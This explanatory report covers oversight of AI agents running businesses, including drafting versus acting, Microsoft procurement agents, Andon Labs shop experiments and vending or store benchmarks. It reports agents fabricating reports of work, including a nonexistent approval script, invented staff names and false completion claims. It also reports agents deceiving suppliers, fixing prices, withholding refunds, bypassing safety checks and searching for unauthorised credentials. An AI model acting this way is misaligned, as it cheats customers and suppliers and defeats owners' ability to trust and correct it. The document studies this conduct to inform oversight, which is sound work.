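# Oversight of AI agents that run business operations

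## What separates an agent that drafts from one that acts?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card. Businesses use agents to follow up with suppliers, answer customers, screen job applicants, set prices and pay invoices. A chatbot returns one answer to one question, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent takes many steps without a person directing each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that much of the difficulty of supervising agents comes from this difference, because the steps come faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

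Human oversight of an AI agent means that people monitor, check, interrupt or override it. In a business, much of this oversight depends on whether the agent drafts or acts. An agent drafts when it prepares a message, an order or a decision that has no effect until someone releases it. It acts when it carries out a step that changes something, such as sending, paying, signing, publishing or deleting. An external action reaches people or systems outside the business. The agent's principal is the person or company it acts for, whose instructions have authority over it.

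### How text becomes an action

A language model produces text, and other software has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own" and describes the usual process as a loop. A business's software sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The software reads the call, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes.

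Whether an agent drafts or acts depends heavily on which tools the software gives it. A model with only a "save draft" tool cannot send an email. With a "send" tool, it can email a complaint to a supplier by writing a nearly identical line of text. A card number is also text, so an agent can spend money if it has a tool that enters the number on a checkout page. With permission to write to a customer database, it can change a delivery address, a credit limit or a price in one line.

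The obvious place to stop the loop is between the model's call and the moment the software runs it. An approval gate is a point where the agent must wait until a person or another system allows the next action. Escalation means passing the proposed action to a person for a decision. A business can instead use an automated reviewer, a separate AI system that allows or blocks actions in place of a human approver. Or it can give a standing authorisation, which is advance permission for a class of actions within stated limits, such as reordering screws from a known supplier for up to $200 a month.

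Some tools are hard to gate. Anthropic publishes tool definitions for controlling a desktop or a browser, and with these tools, clicking "Save draft" and clicking "Pay now" are the same kind of call aimed at different spots on the screen. A gate that checks only the tool's name can't block one without blocking the other. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and the business's software usually sees these calls only after they have run. A business that objects to them has to leave those tools switched off from the start.

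### A late supplier

Suppose a furniture maker has ordered 2,000 hinges for $5,000, and the delivery is nine days late. The firm's agent has access to the mailbox, the ordering system and the company card. It reads the email thread, drafts a complaint, sends it, cancels the order and buys the same hinges elsewhere for $5,800.

| Step | What changes | Who is affected | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
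| Read the thread | Nothing about the order, though the emails' text goes to the company that runs the model | The firm, and anyone whose details are in the thread | There is little to undo, but the firm cannot take back the copy by itself |
| Draft a complaint | A new text sits in the drafts folder | The firm | Yes, by deleting it |
| Send the complaint | The supplier holds a written accusation | The supplier's staff, and the buyer who deals with them | No, though a correction or apology can follow |
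| Cancel the order | The supplier stops work or sells the hinges to someone else | The supplier, and the firm's own workshop | Only if the supplier agrees, perhaps at a new price or date |
| Buy elsewhere | The firm owes or has paid $5,800 under a new contract | The new supplier, and the firm's accounts | Partly, depending on the seller's terms for returns |

Whether a step can be undone also depends on what the agent does next, because each later step that builds on it makes undoing it more expensive. In the first hour after the cancellation, a phone call may restore the order with no harm done. Once the agent has bought the replacements, restoring the order leaves the firm with 4,000 hinges and $10,800 to pay. The sequence of steps matters too, since buying before cancelling risks paying twice and cancelling first risks having no hinges at all.

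Four properties account for most of the differences in the table. One is reversibility, or how fully, how quickly and at whose cost an action can be undone. The firm can delete its draft completely, immediately and for free. It might get most of the $5,800 back, but that would take some weeks and a restocking fee.

An agent that acts can also affect outsiders, such as a supplier who never agreed to deal with an agent. The firm can correct an internal mistake by itself, but once an action has reached the supplier, the firm needs the supplier's cooperation to undo it.

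An agent that acts can also commit the firm financially or legally. A payment is the obvious example, but an email that spends no money can also create a commitment. If the complaint says that delivery by Friday would be fine, the supplier may treat Friday as the new deadline. If the contract gave the furniture maker no right to cancel over a nine-day delay, cancelling may breach the contract.

Disclosure of information is the easiest property to miss. A forceful complaint to a supplier might mention that the workshop runs out of hinges on Thursday and has no other source. The supplier then knows how badly the firm needs the goods and can charge more for the next order. The firm can't take this information back, as it might recover a payment through a refund.

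An action can have some of these properties without the others, so a single "risk" score leaves out a lot of information. Asking a rival supplier for a quote discloses information but doesn't commit the firm to anything. Deleting the only copy of the contract may be irreversible, even though it reaches nobody outside the firm.

Published lists of risk factors overlap with these four. Singapore's government launched an official framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the framework, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ties the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, lists further factors from the framework, including access to sensitive data and how much error the field of work can tolerate.

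Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers attach four labels to a tool they make: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so an unlabelled tool is treated as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside systems. The repetition label is relevant to the hinge example because an agent that loses its connection and retries may buy 2,000 hinges twice.

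But the labels fit business use only loosely. The standard contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and sending a complaint counts as additive because it destroys nothing, even though it cannot be undone. Buying hinges is additive too. None of the labels covers money or disclosure. They are also only hints, and software that uses them must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

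### One product on both sides of the line

A commercial agent already does the first part of the furniture maker's job. Microsoft's *Follow up on purchase orders by using the Procurement Agent (production-ready preview)* describes an agent in Dynamics 365, the company's software for purchasing and stock. By default, the agent looks for orders that a supplier has not confirmed and orders at least a day past their confirmed delivery date. It drafts an email to each supplier in a tone the user chose in advance (casual or formal, urgent or not). The buyer then edits the draft and sends it.

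The agent moves from drafting to acting when an administrator turns on automatic sending, which is off by default. The model itself doesn't have to change. Emails then go out without anyone reviewing them first. They come from the agent's own address instead of the buyer's, with a mandatory footer that might tell the supplier that AI helped write the message. Small defaults also matter more. If the agent groups its emails by supplier and nobody has marked one of a supplier's addresses as preferred, it picks one arbitrarily. A buyer reviewing the draft might notice that a complaint is addressed to the wrong department, but with automatic sending, nobody checks the address before the supplier receives the email.

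According to Microsoft's training page *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent*, the agent sorts each incoming supplier email into one of four groups. If a supplier confirms an order, the agent marks the order as confirmed. If a supplier asks for a change, the agent extracts the change and highlights it. If a supplier says it cannot fulfil the order, the agent cancels the order. Unclear messages stay in the queue for a person. The product therefore waits for a buyer before sending a reminder but can cancel an order by itself, and the safety of that cancellation depends on the sorting. For example, "We can't do Friday, would Tuesday suit you?" is a request for a change, and an agent that classified it as a refusal would cancel an order the supplier was about to deliver.

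### Drafts that act, and people who don't decide

Even a tool that only saves drafts can have effects, because other software may act on what it saves. Many firms run small automations that forward, print or import whatever appears in a certain folder. If the furniture maker's agent saves a cancellation letter to a shared folder, and a nightly job emails the contents of that folder to suppliers, the letter goes out although nobody released it. Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)* describes a milder example, in which a supplier's change request automatically triggers an analysis of how the change would affect stock, production and customer deliveries. A purchaser then decides whether to accept the change, although the technology doesn't require the chain to stop there.

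An agent can disclose a firm's information through a web page without ordering anything. If told to find the price of replacement hinges but not to order them, it may fill in a supplier's quotation form, giving the supplier the firm's name, the quantity and the date by which it needs the goods. Some pages transmit what a visitor types before the visitor presses "Submit", so stopping the agent at that point can be too late. A search query also discloses information to the search engine's operator.

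Internal records take longer to have an effect. An agent that marks the hinge order as confirmed hasn't sent a message or spent any money, but the workshop manager then sees the confirmed date and books two people for the assembly. An agent might also write in the supplier's file that "the supplier accepted responsibility for the delay", and two months later a bookkeeper might rely on that note to withhold a payment. By then, nobody may remember that an agent wrote it or which email it was based on.

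A rough test for most of these cases is to ask what would happen if everyone left the agent's output alone. The complaint in a private drafts folder would stay there, so the agent only drafted it. The letter in the watched folder would be sent, and the confirmed order would affect the workshop's schedule that week, so in both cases the agent acted, whatever the tool is called. Applying the test requires knowledge of the firm's other systems, which the people who set up an agent do not always have.

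The line between drafting and acting also fails when a person sends drafts without reading them. A buyer who sends forty unread drafts in a morning has in effect handed the decision to the agent, even though the agent has formally only drafted, and the supplier has no way to tell. In Microsoft's product, a message that a user sends comes from that user's own address, and the footer about AI is optional when automatic sending is off. An unread draft can therefore look more like a person's considered words than an automatic email would.

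It is hard to tell from outside how often an agent that only drafts is in effect making decisions. Microsoft reports that Farmlands Cooperative, a farmer-owned rural supplier in New Zealand, uses an agent to summarise suppliers' requested changes for staff to approve and to draft follow-ups on delayed orders. By this account, the agent automates half of the cooperative's email traffic about purchase orders and is expected to save about 20 hours a week. These figures come from the vendor, and the hours are a forecast. The saving could come from less typing, which leaves decisions with staff, or from less reading, which shifts part of those decisions to the agent.

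Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. This is partly because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it independently (automation bias) and because they scrutinize approval requests less carefully after answering many of them (approval fatigue).

### Four functions instead of two

Human-factors research could describe this difference well before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Earlier schemes placed automation on a single scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

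In the hinge example, reading the thread is gathering. Working out that the order is nine days late and that stock lasts until Thursday is analysis. Deciding whether to complain, cancel or wait another week is choosing, and sending, cancelling and paying are carrying out. A drafting agent gathers and analyses almost entirely by itself and leaves a person to carry out the decision. An acting agent also carries out the decision.

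An agent that drafts a complaint for a buyer has already made a choice, and the buyer sees that option but not the phone call that might have worked better. The buyer still does most of the choosing if they read the thread and rewrite the draft, but none if they send it unread. They then only carry out the agent's choice, even though carrying it out is the part a machine could do most easily. By contrast, an agent with standing authorisation to reorder screws carries out a choice that a person made months ago, at least in outline.

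"Drafting" and "acting" describe who carries out a step, but most people who ask for human approval care about who chose it. Requiring approval addresses that concern only if the approver does some of the choosing. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. For example, a buyer who used to write to suppliers now judges letters drafted by an agent.

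### How many companies use agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

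The numbers are much lower within any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the survey, gives 12 per cent for IT, 11 per cent for knowledge management, 10 per cent for software engineering and 3 per cent for manufacturing, the lowest of any function. Even among companies that have adopted agents somewhere, only a minority still use them to run everyday operations.

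The survey records what individuals say about their employers, and it heavily overrepresents large companies, with 36 per cent of respondents working for organisations above the $1 billion mark. Tinkoff and colleagues define agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and execute several steps autonomously. Read strictly, this excludes an agent that only drafts. Respondents may have counted such agents anyway, and the percentages do not separate agents that draft emails for a buyer to send from agents that send emails themselves.

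## What happened when agents were given a business to run?

A handful of small shops run by AI agents show what agents do in more detail than company surveys do. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that evaluates the safety of AI models, built most of the well-documented ones, and Anthropic hosted the first in its office. Andon also builds simulated businesses, in which researchers can run the same year several times and count how often an agent loses money or lies.

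### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company gave the model, nicknamed Claudius, a starting balance, told it to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the products, set prices on the checkout system and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging app. The customers were Anthropic employees.

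Claudius could do less than its instructions suggested. It could search the real web for suppliers, but its email tool could not send real email. Andon's staff acted as the wholesaler without telling the model, and they restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Claudius could change prices, grant discounts and make promises to customers by itself, but people handled every delivery.

The shop lost money. One employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sells online for $15, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many of the cubes and sold them at a loss. Customers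 also talked it into giving them discount codes and some free goods, including a cube. When someone pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist.

The agents needed only two tools to make most of these mistakes, one for changing prices and one for messaging colleagues, and few businesses would consider either dangerous.

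On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon employee who did not exist. When a real Andon employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which the episode was explained as an April Fool's joke. After that, Claudius went back to selling snacks.

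Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It concedes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius's instructions described the Slack channel as email. Claudius's threat to replace the restocking service had no consequences because the threat's target was running the experiment. A contractor who received the same message from an ordinary client might have started looking for other work.

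### More machines, and people who made the purchases

Andon Labs soon had machines in other offices, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of them, at AI companies and related firms. Together they had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Agents built on six models made the business decisions. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in to help.

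One agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, announced a "happy hour" during which everything cost $1, including special orders. When a customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, the agent added one to the order for $1. It agreed to sell another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 with that credit. The agent estimated that it had promised about $493,000 of goods for $40 of revenue. After someone questioned whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent asked Andon for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Cancelling was easy because these customers were mostly trying to see what they could get away with, but it may be harder for a shop that has confirmed an order to a member of the public.

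People did stop some actions before they took effect. A customer pretending to have a $1 million budget asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer blocked it. Andon's staff also handled refunds by hand. When they were slow to respond, one agent wrote pages in capital letters about a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with useless notes and tasks. A business has to plan for the possibility that an agent may keep acting while it waits for a person.

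By December 2025 the Anthropic shop was doing much better. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase, describes two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Claudius, which ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5, now had a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered. Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay suppliers, so it had to go to a person before each purchase. Anthropic also added a second agent to design custom merchandise and a third to act as chief executive.

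Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credits much of this to its staff instructing Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting prices or waits to customers. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. The newer models' contribution is hard to separate because the tools and instructions changed at the same time. The later figures also overstate Claudius's improvement, because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of haggling for discounts.

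Several near misses from this phase involved the law. In one, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January. The agents proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price moved. The US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned the law.

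On another occasion, an employee reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius wanted to message the thieves, although nobody had identified them, and then tried to recruit the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague had to point out that this was well below California's minimum wage and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. In a vote to name the chief-executive agent, a staff member made unsupported claims about how colleagues had voted, and Claudius ended up announcing that Mihir, a human employee, was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control.

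A human check on purchases would have caught none of these at the start, because each began as a message and Claudius could send messages freely. The onion deal was stopped because a colleague happened to be reading the channel and to know about an obscure law.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break both versions of the set-up in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent there started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. Few shops have customers this determined to cheat them, but any shop open to the public may get some.

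### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon took a much larger step in April 2026 with Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. NDTV's *Andon Market* reports that Andon gave its agent, Luna, a three-year lease, a $100,000 budget and a credit card. With the card, Luna could buy things without the check used in the office shop, where a person made every purchase.

Reporters who covered the shop describe a similar division of work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists hiring, stock, prices, customer contact and supplier relationships among Luna's responsibilities, while human attendants greet visitors and restock the shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. The products it chose included the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI. Luna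 also hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's voice, gives more detail about when the agent seeks help. By its account, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and goes to "the Board" when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is unsure about strategy. The post gives examples from one week, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on consignment, and a change to an employee's schedule. It was a response to someone who asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's. A few examples picked by the agent are a poor substitute for those logs, especially since agents in Andon's earlier experiments described things that never happened.

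Andon's café in Stockholm, which opened the same month, has an agent called Mona. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all on its own. Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, says no humans make decisions in the business, although people still do the physical work.

Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of the first week, when Mona, the AI agent running the café, ordered 120 eggs even though the café has no stove. When staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for use in fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf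 they named the "Hall of Shame". Checking with a barista first would have prevented the egg order, but Mona could buy without asking the staff.

There is little financial information about the café. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) without saying what period this covers. It adds that Mona lost money on an event the agent had taken on for exposure. The café's profit can't be calculated from sales without its wages, rent and stock costs.

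| Business | What the agent could do alone | What people did or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Choose products, set prices, give discounts, answer customers | Played the wholesaler and stocked the fridge |
| Project Vend, phase two | The same, plus collecting payments from customers | Checked purchases, and stopped the onion contract and the job offer |
| Andon Market | Choose products and prices, deal with suppliers, spend from a card, select staff | Serve customers and stock shelves, with Andon Labs as legal employer |
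| Andon Café | Order stock, advertise jobs, interview applicants, make offers | Serve customers, and tell the agent what the kitchen cannot cook |

Both businesses have protection that an ordinary shop lacks. Andon guarantees the San Francisco staff's wages regardless of sales, and it can treat a bad month as a research result. Some customers come because an AI runs the place, and press coverage brings in more of them. The sales figures are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could keep a shop open without a sponsor. The purchasing errors are better evidence about ordinary businesses, because any café without a stove would have had the same trouble using 120 eggs, even if it had no sponsor.

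Andon began offering its set-up to other businesses in September 2026, through a product called Pion. Skyfall AI announced in July 2026 that it planned to buy an existing company and put an AI chief executive in charge. It is unclear whether the purchase went ahead. An established firm would be a harder test than a new boutique, because it would come with contracts, debts and employees who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

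### Reports of work that never happened

Owners often supervise an agent by reading its reports. Several of these agents reported things that were untrue, in enough detail to be convincing.

Andon Labs asked one agent, running on GPT-5, how it was using Amazon. The agent described a script that logged in, filled the shopping cart and stopped at the final button so that a person could approve the purchase. It had no such script. When an employee challenged it, the agent named the tool and listed its inputs and outputs. Even after the employee threatened to shut it down, it only offered to stop using the tool. A manager who believed the agent would have thought that an approval step was in place.

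A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, told a customer that a pricing team reviewed every price change. When the customer asked for the team members' names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had none to give, then made up four names.

The journalist Evan Ratliff saw the same behaviour at HurumoAI, a start-up he staffed with AI agents in 2025. In an article for *Wired*, he describes a phone call from the agent that served as his chief technology officer. The agent told him that user testing had finished and that the app's performance on mobile phones had improved by 40 per cent, but there had been no user testing.

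It is often hard to tell whether an agent's false report is deliberate. Andon Labs thinks most of its cases were unintentional, for example because the correct information no longer fitted in the text the model could process at once, or because the agent forgot to check. These agents usually apologised and corrected themselves when someone objected. The Amazon script looked more like deliberate deception to Andon, since the agent kept defending it. Either way, the owner needs to check any claim that an order has gone out against the supplier's confirmation or the bank statement, because the agent's own report may be false.

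### A vending machine that exists only in software

A real shop runs only once, so it is hard to tell whether poor results are due to the agent or to chance, whereas a simulation can be repeated. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the test that led to Project Vend, gave each model a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agent looked up products and wholesalers, ordered by email and waited a few days for delivery. It then told a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to stock the machine. Another AI model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated daily sales from prices, weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

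Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93. A person who did the same task for five hours, with no preparation, finished with $844.05. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that collapsed. Only one person attempted the task, so we can't tell how much human results would vary, although the participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried.

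Most collapses began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email. They often arrived later that day. When restocking failed, the agent did not wait or check again, as a person would have. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived. It threatened legal action every day, with shorter and shorter deadlines, until it gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. In another run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing the tool calls it was about to make without making them.

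The evidence suggests that too little memory did not cause these failures. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

Although these are early models, their runs are still useful because they show how a factual mistake leads to an external action. Haiku was wrong about the delivery, and it could send emails that nobody checked. In a real business, the supplier would have received all of its threats.

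### Can a model beat a simple program?

Two simulations from October 2026 use much newer models. Each compares them with a conventional program that runs the business by fixed rules, which is a more demanding comparison than an amateur's single attempt.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines, supplied by one warehouse, for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to arrive, goods expire, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan, so an agent can go bankrupt by leaving machines empty or by visiting them too often. The rule-based program estimates demand from the past 30 days, orders enough to meet it, and restocks weekly.

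All five models made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. It did so in all three of its runs, averaging 309,350 yuan against the program's 210,970. GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 fell short in every run, with averages between about 92,000 and 148,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimated model fees were about 80 times those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while its assets grew about 2.9 times as much.

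The failures are more mundane than those in Vending-Bench. Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, although some of them weren't selling, and bought 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek's agent paid for a second visit in two days to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the first. GLM-5.3-Flash tried four shipments that the warehouse could not fill, corrected them, and tried the same four again five days later. Shi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't claim to know how common they are. Across the experiment, daily growth was lower near the end than near the beginning in 13 of 15 runs, which suggests that experience did not reliably make the agents better managers, though changes in stock and season could also explain part of the decline.

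AutoVend's simulated customers are based on sales records from 99 real machines, and total sales in a validation test came within 0.7 per cent of the real figure. But the customers' responses to price changes are assumptions, so AutoVend is better evidence about stock control than about pricing.

The other test, *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), uses an online clothing shop built on real commerce software, with 18 months of invented order history and 40 suppliers. Customers keep ordering whether or not the agent is ready. The agent can take only a limited number of actions in each period, so reading a report uses up an action that could have shipped an order. Seven models each faced 11 scenarios lasting 30 to 45 days, including a supplier's failure and a sudden, unannounced drop in demand. The score runs from 0 to 1. Growth in the shop's assets counts for 70 per cent, reliable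 shipping and returns for 20 per cent, and staying active for 10 per cent.

No model matched the best rule-based program on average. Eleven people with e-commerce experience, using the same tools, also fell short of it, but narrowly beat the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They shipped 96 per cent of orders on time and were more reliable than any model, while DeepSeek did slightly better on growth. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because they could retry once and contributed one selected result per scenario, while each model's score is the average of three attempts. The program also has an advantage, because the people who wrote it designed the shop.

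| Simulation and measure | Rule-based program | Best model | Weakest model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench: average final net worth, from $500 | Not included | $2,217.93 | $273.70 | $844.05 (one person) |
| AutoVend: average final net assets, from 40,000 yuan | 210,970 | 309,350 | 91,520 | Not included |
| StoreBench: average score out of 1 | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.387 | 0.708 |

Results changed a great deal when Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran the shop for a full year. Four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, scored above 0.96. The longer period is only one possible explanation, because the year also had no sudden shocks and the models worked through Claude Code, more capable software for running agents. A business choosing an agent would want to know how much of its performance comes from the surrounding software rather than the model, but this experiment can't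 separate the two.

The year-long runs also produced a new kind of failure, in which agents stopped working. In four of nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly stated that a background process was running the shop, and then waited. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent declared its work complete halfway through the year and stopped. An owner who watched only for alarming actions would have missed both failures, because the agents were taking no action.

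Training can improve some of this. The same team trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on five shorter scenarios, and the share of test runs that ended in profit rose from 3 to 72 per cent. The gains came mainly from shipping orders and handling returns more reliably. The trained model still did little repricing or restocking and passed only 3 of 99 runs.

### Misconduct that pays

So far the agents mostly hurt their own businesses. An agent can also help its business by cheating someone. Overseers can see the first problem in the profit figures but may miss the second. In StoreBench, some agents showed bad judgement by offering customers less than the full refund. The customers refused, the deadlines passed, and the shop paid fines larger than the refunds it had tried to avoid. In the second version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated a customer by saying it had processed a refund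 when it had kept the money.

Each run of Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the benchmark averages five runs per model and adds hostile suppliers and delays. Models start with $500 and are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59, beating Gemini 3 Pro's previous record of $5,478.16. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, the model also tried to coordinate prices with competitors and deceived suppliers about how much it had bought before. The unpaid refund, which Inc. puts at $3.50, was trivial next to the profit, so a reviewer looking at the accounts would have seen a record year.

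It is debatable how much the instruction to "do whatever it takes" explains the behavior. The wording encourages a model to treat the exercise as a game, and a person can bluff in a board game without being dishonest in life. But a well-behaved employee given the same instruction would still pay refunds, and an owner might write something similar without meaning to permit fraud.

Later models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' May 2026 post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. A month later, Claude Fable 5 was deceptive again. Andon's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and that it planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations that Andon runs internally,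 Fable 5 joined price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, although reports differ on whether it earned this alone or in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents compete. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 pricing truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Unlike in the onion affair, the agent recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

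Anthropic had reached a different conclusion from its own tests. Only days before Andon published, it described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed's summary of a TechCrunch report. The two findings could both be right, because Anthropic relied on standard audits, while Andon put the model in a competition with money at stake. A firm that plans to give an agent a sales target has more reason to look at tests like Andon's.

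A model in a simulation may also suspect that it is in one. Andon found this suspicion in Opus 4.8's reasoning, and it can distort results in either direction. A model may cheat because it thinks no real customer exists, in which case the test overstates how much it would cheat in a real shop. Or it may decline to collude because it expects to be penalised in the simulation, which is how *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* interprets some of that model's good conduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave ethical reasons for refusing. A small lie about a rival's quote is rarely punished in a real market, so a model that behaves well because it expects punishment might not behave well there.

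According to TechFeed, Petersson replied that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business, the way people can tell a video game from real life. If models can't, an agent might lie to a real supplier because it thinks it is in a benchmark.

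## Why do agents act when they were asked only to prepare?

Andon's shop agents had permission for most of what they did, even when it turned out badly. Other agents have deleted or changed things after someone told them to wait. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's programming agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may understand the goal but take more initiative than the user would approve. It may misjudge what the action will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said at the time that it was not seeing this in practice.

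Incidents suggest two further causes. An agent can lose an instruction from its working memory during a long job, or it can treat a vague request as permission to act. Many of the best-documented cases involve programming agents, but agents that handle email or orders can fail in the same ways.

### Too much initiative

In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for help, it searched settings and configuration files for other credentials it could use. In another, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing some software, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Both steps would have helped finish the job. An office agent might similarly pay a supplier with the director's saved card after the bank declines the company's.

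This behaviour is usually called *overeager*. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as taking actions that make sense for the goal but the user never authorised, on harmless tasks the agent could have completed within its limits. In one of its examples, three of four programming agents destroyed an old settings file.

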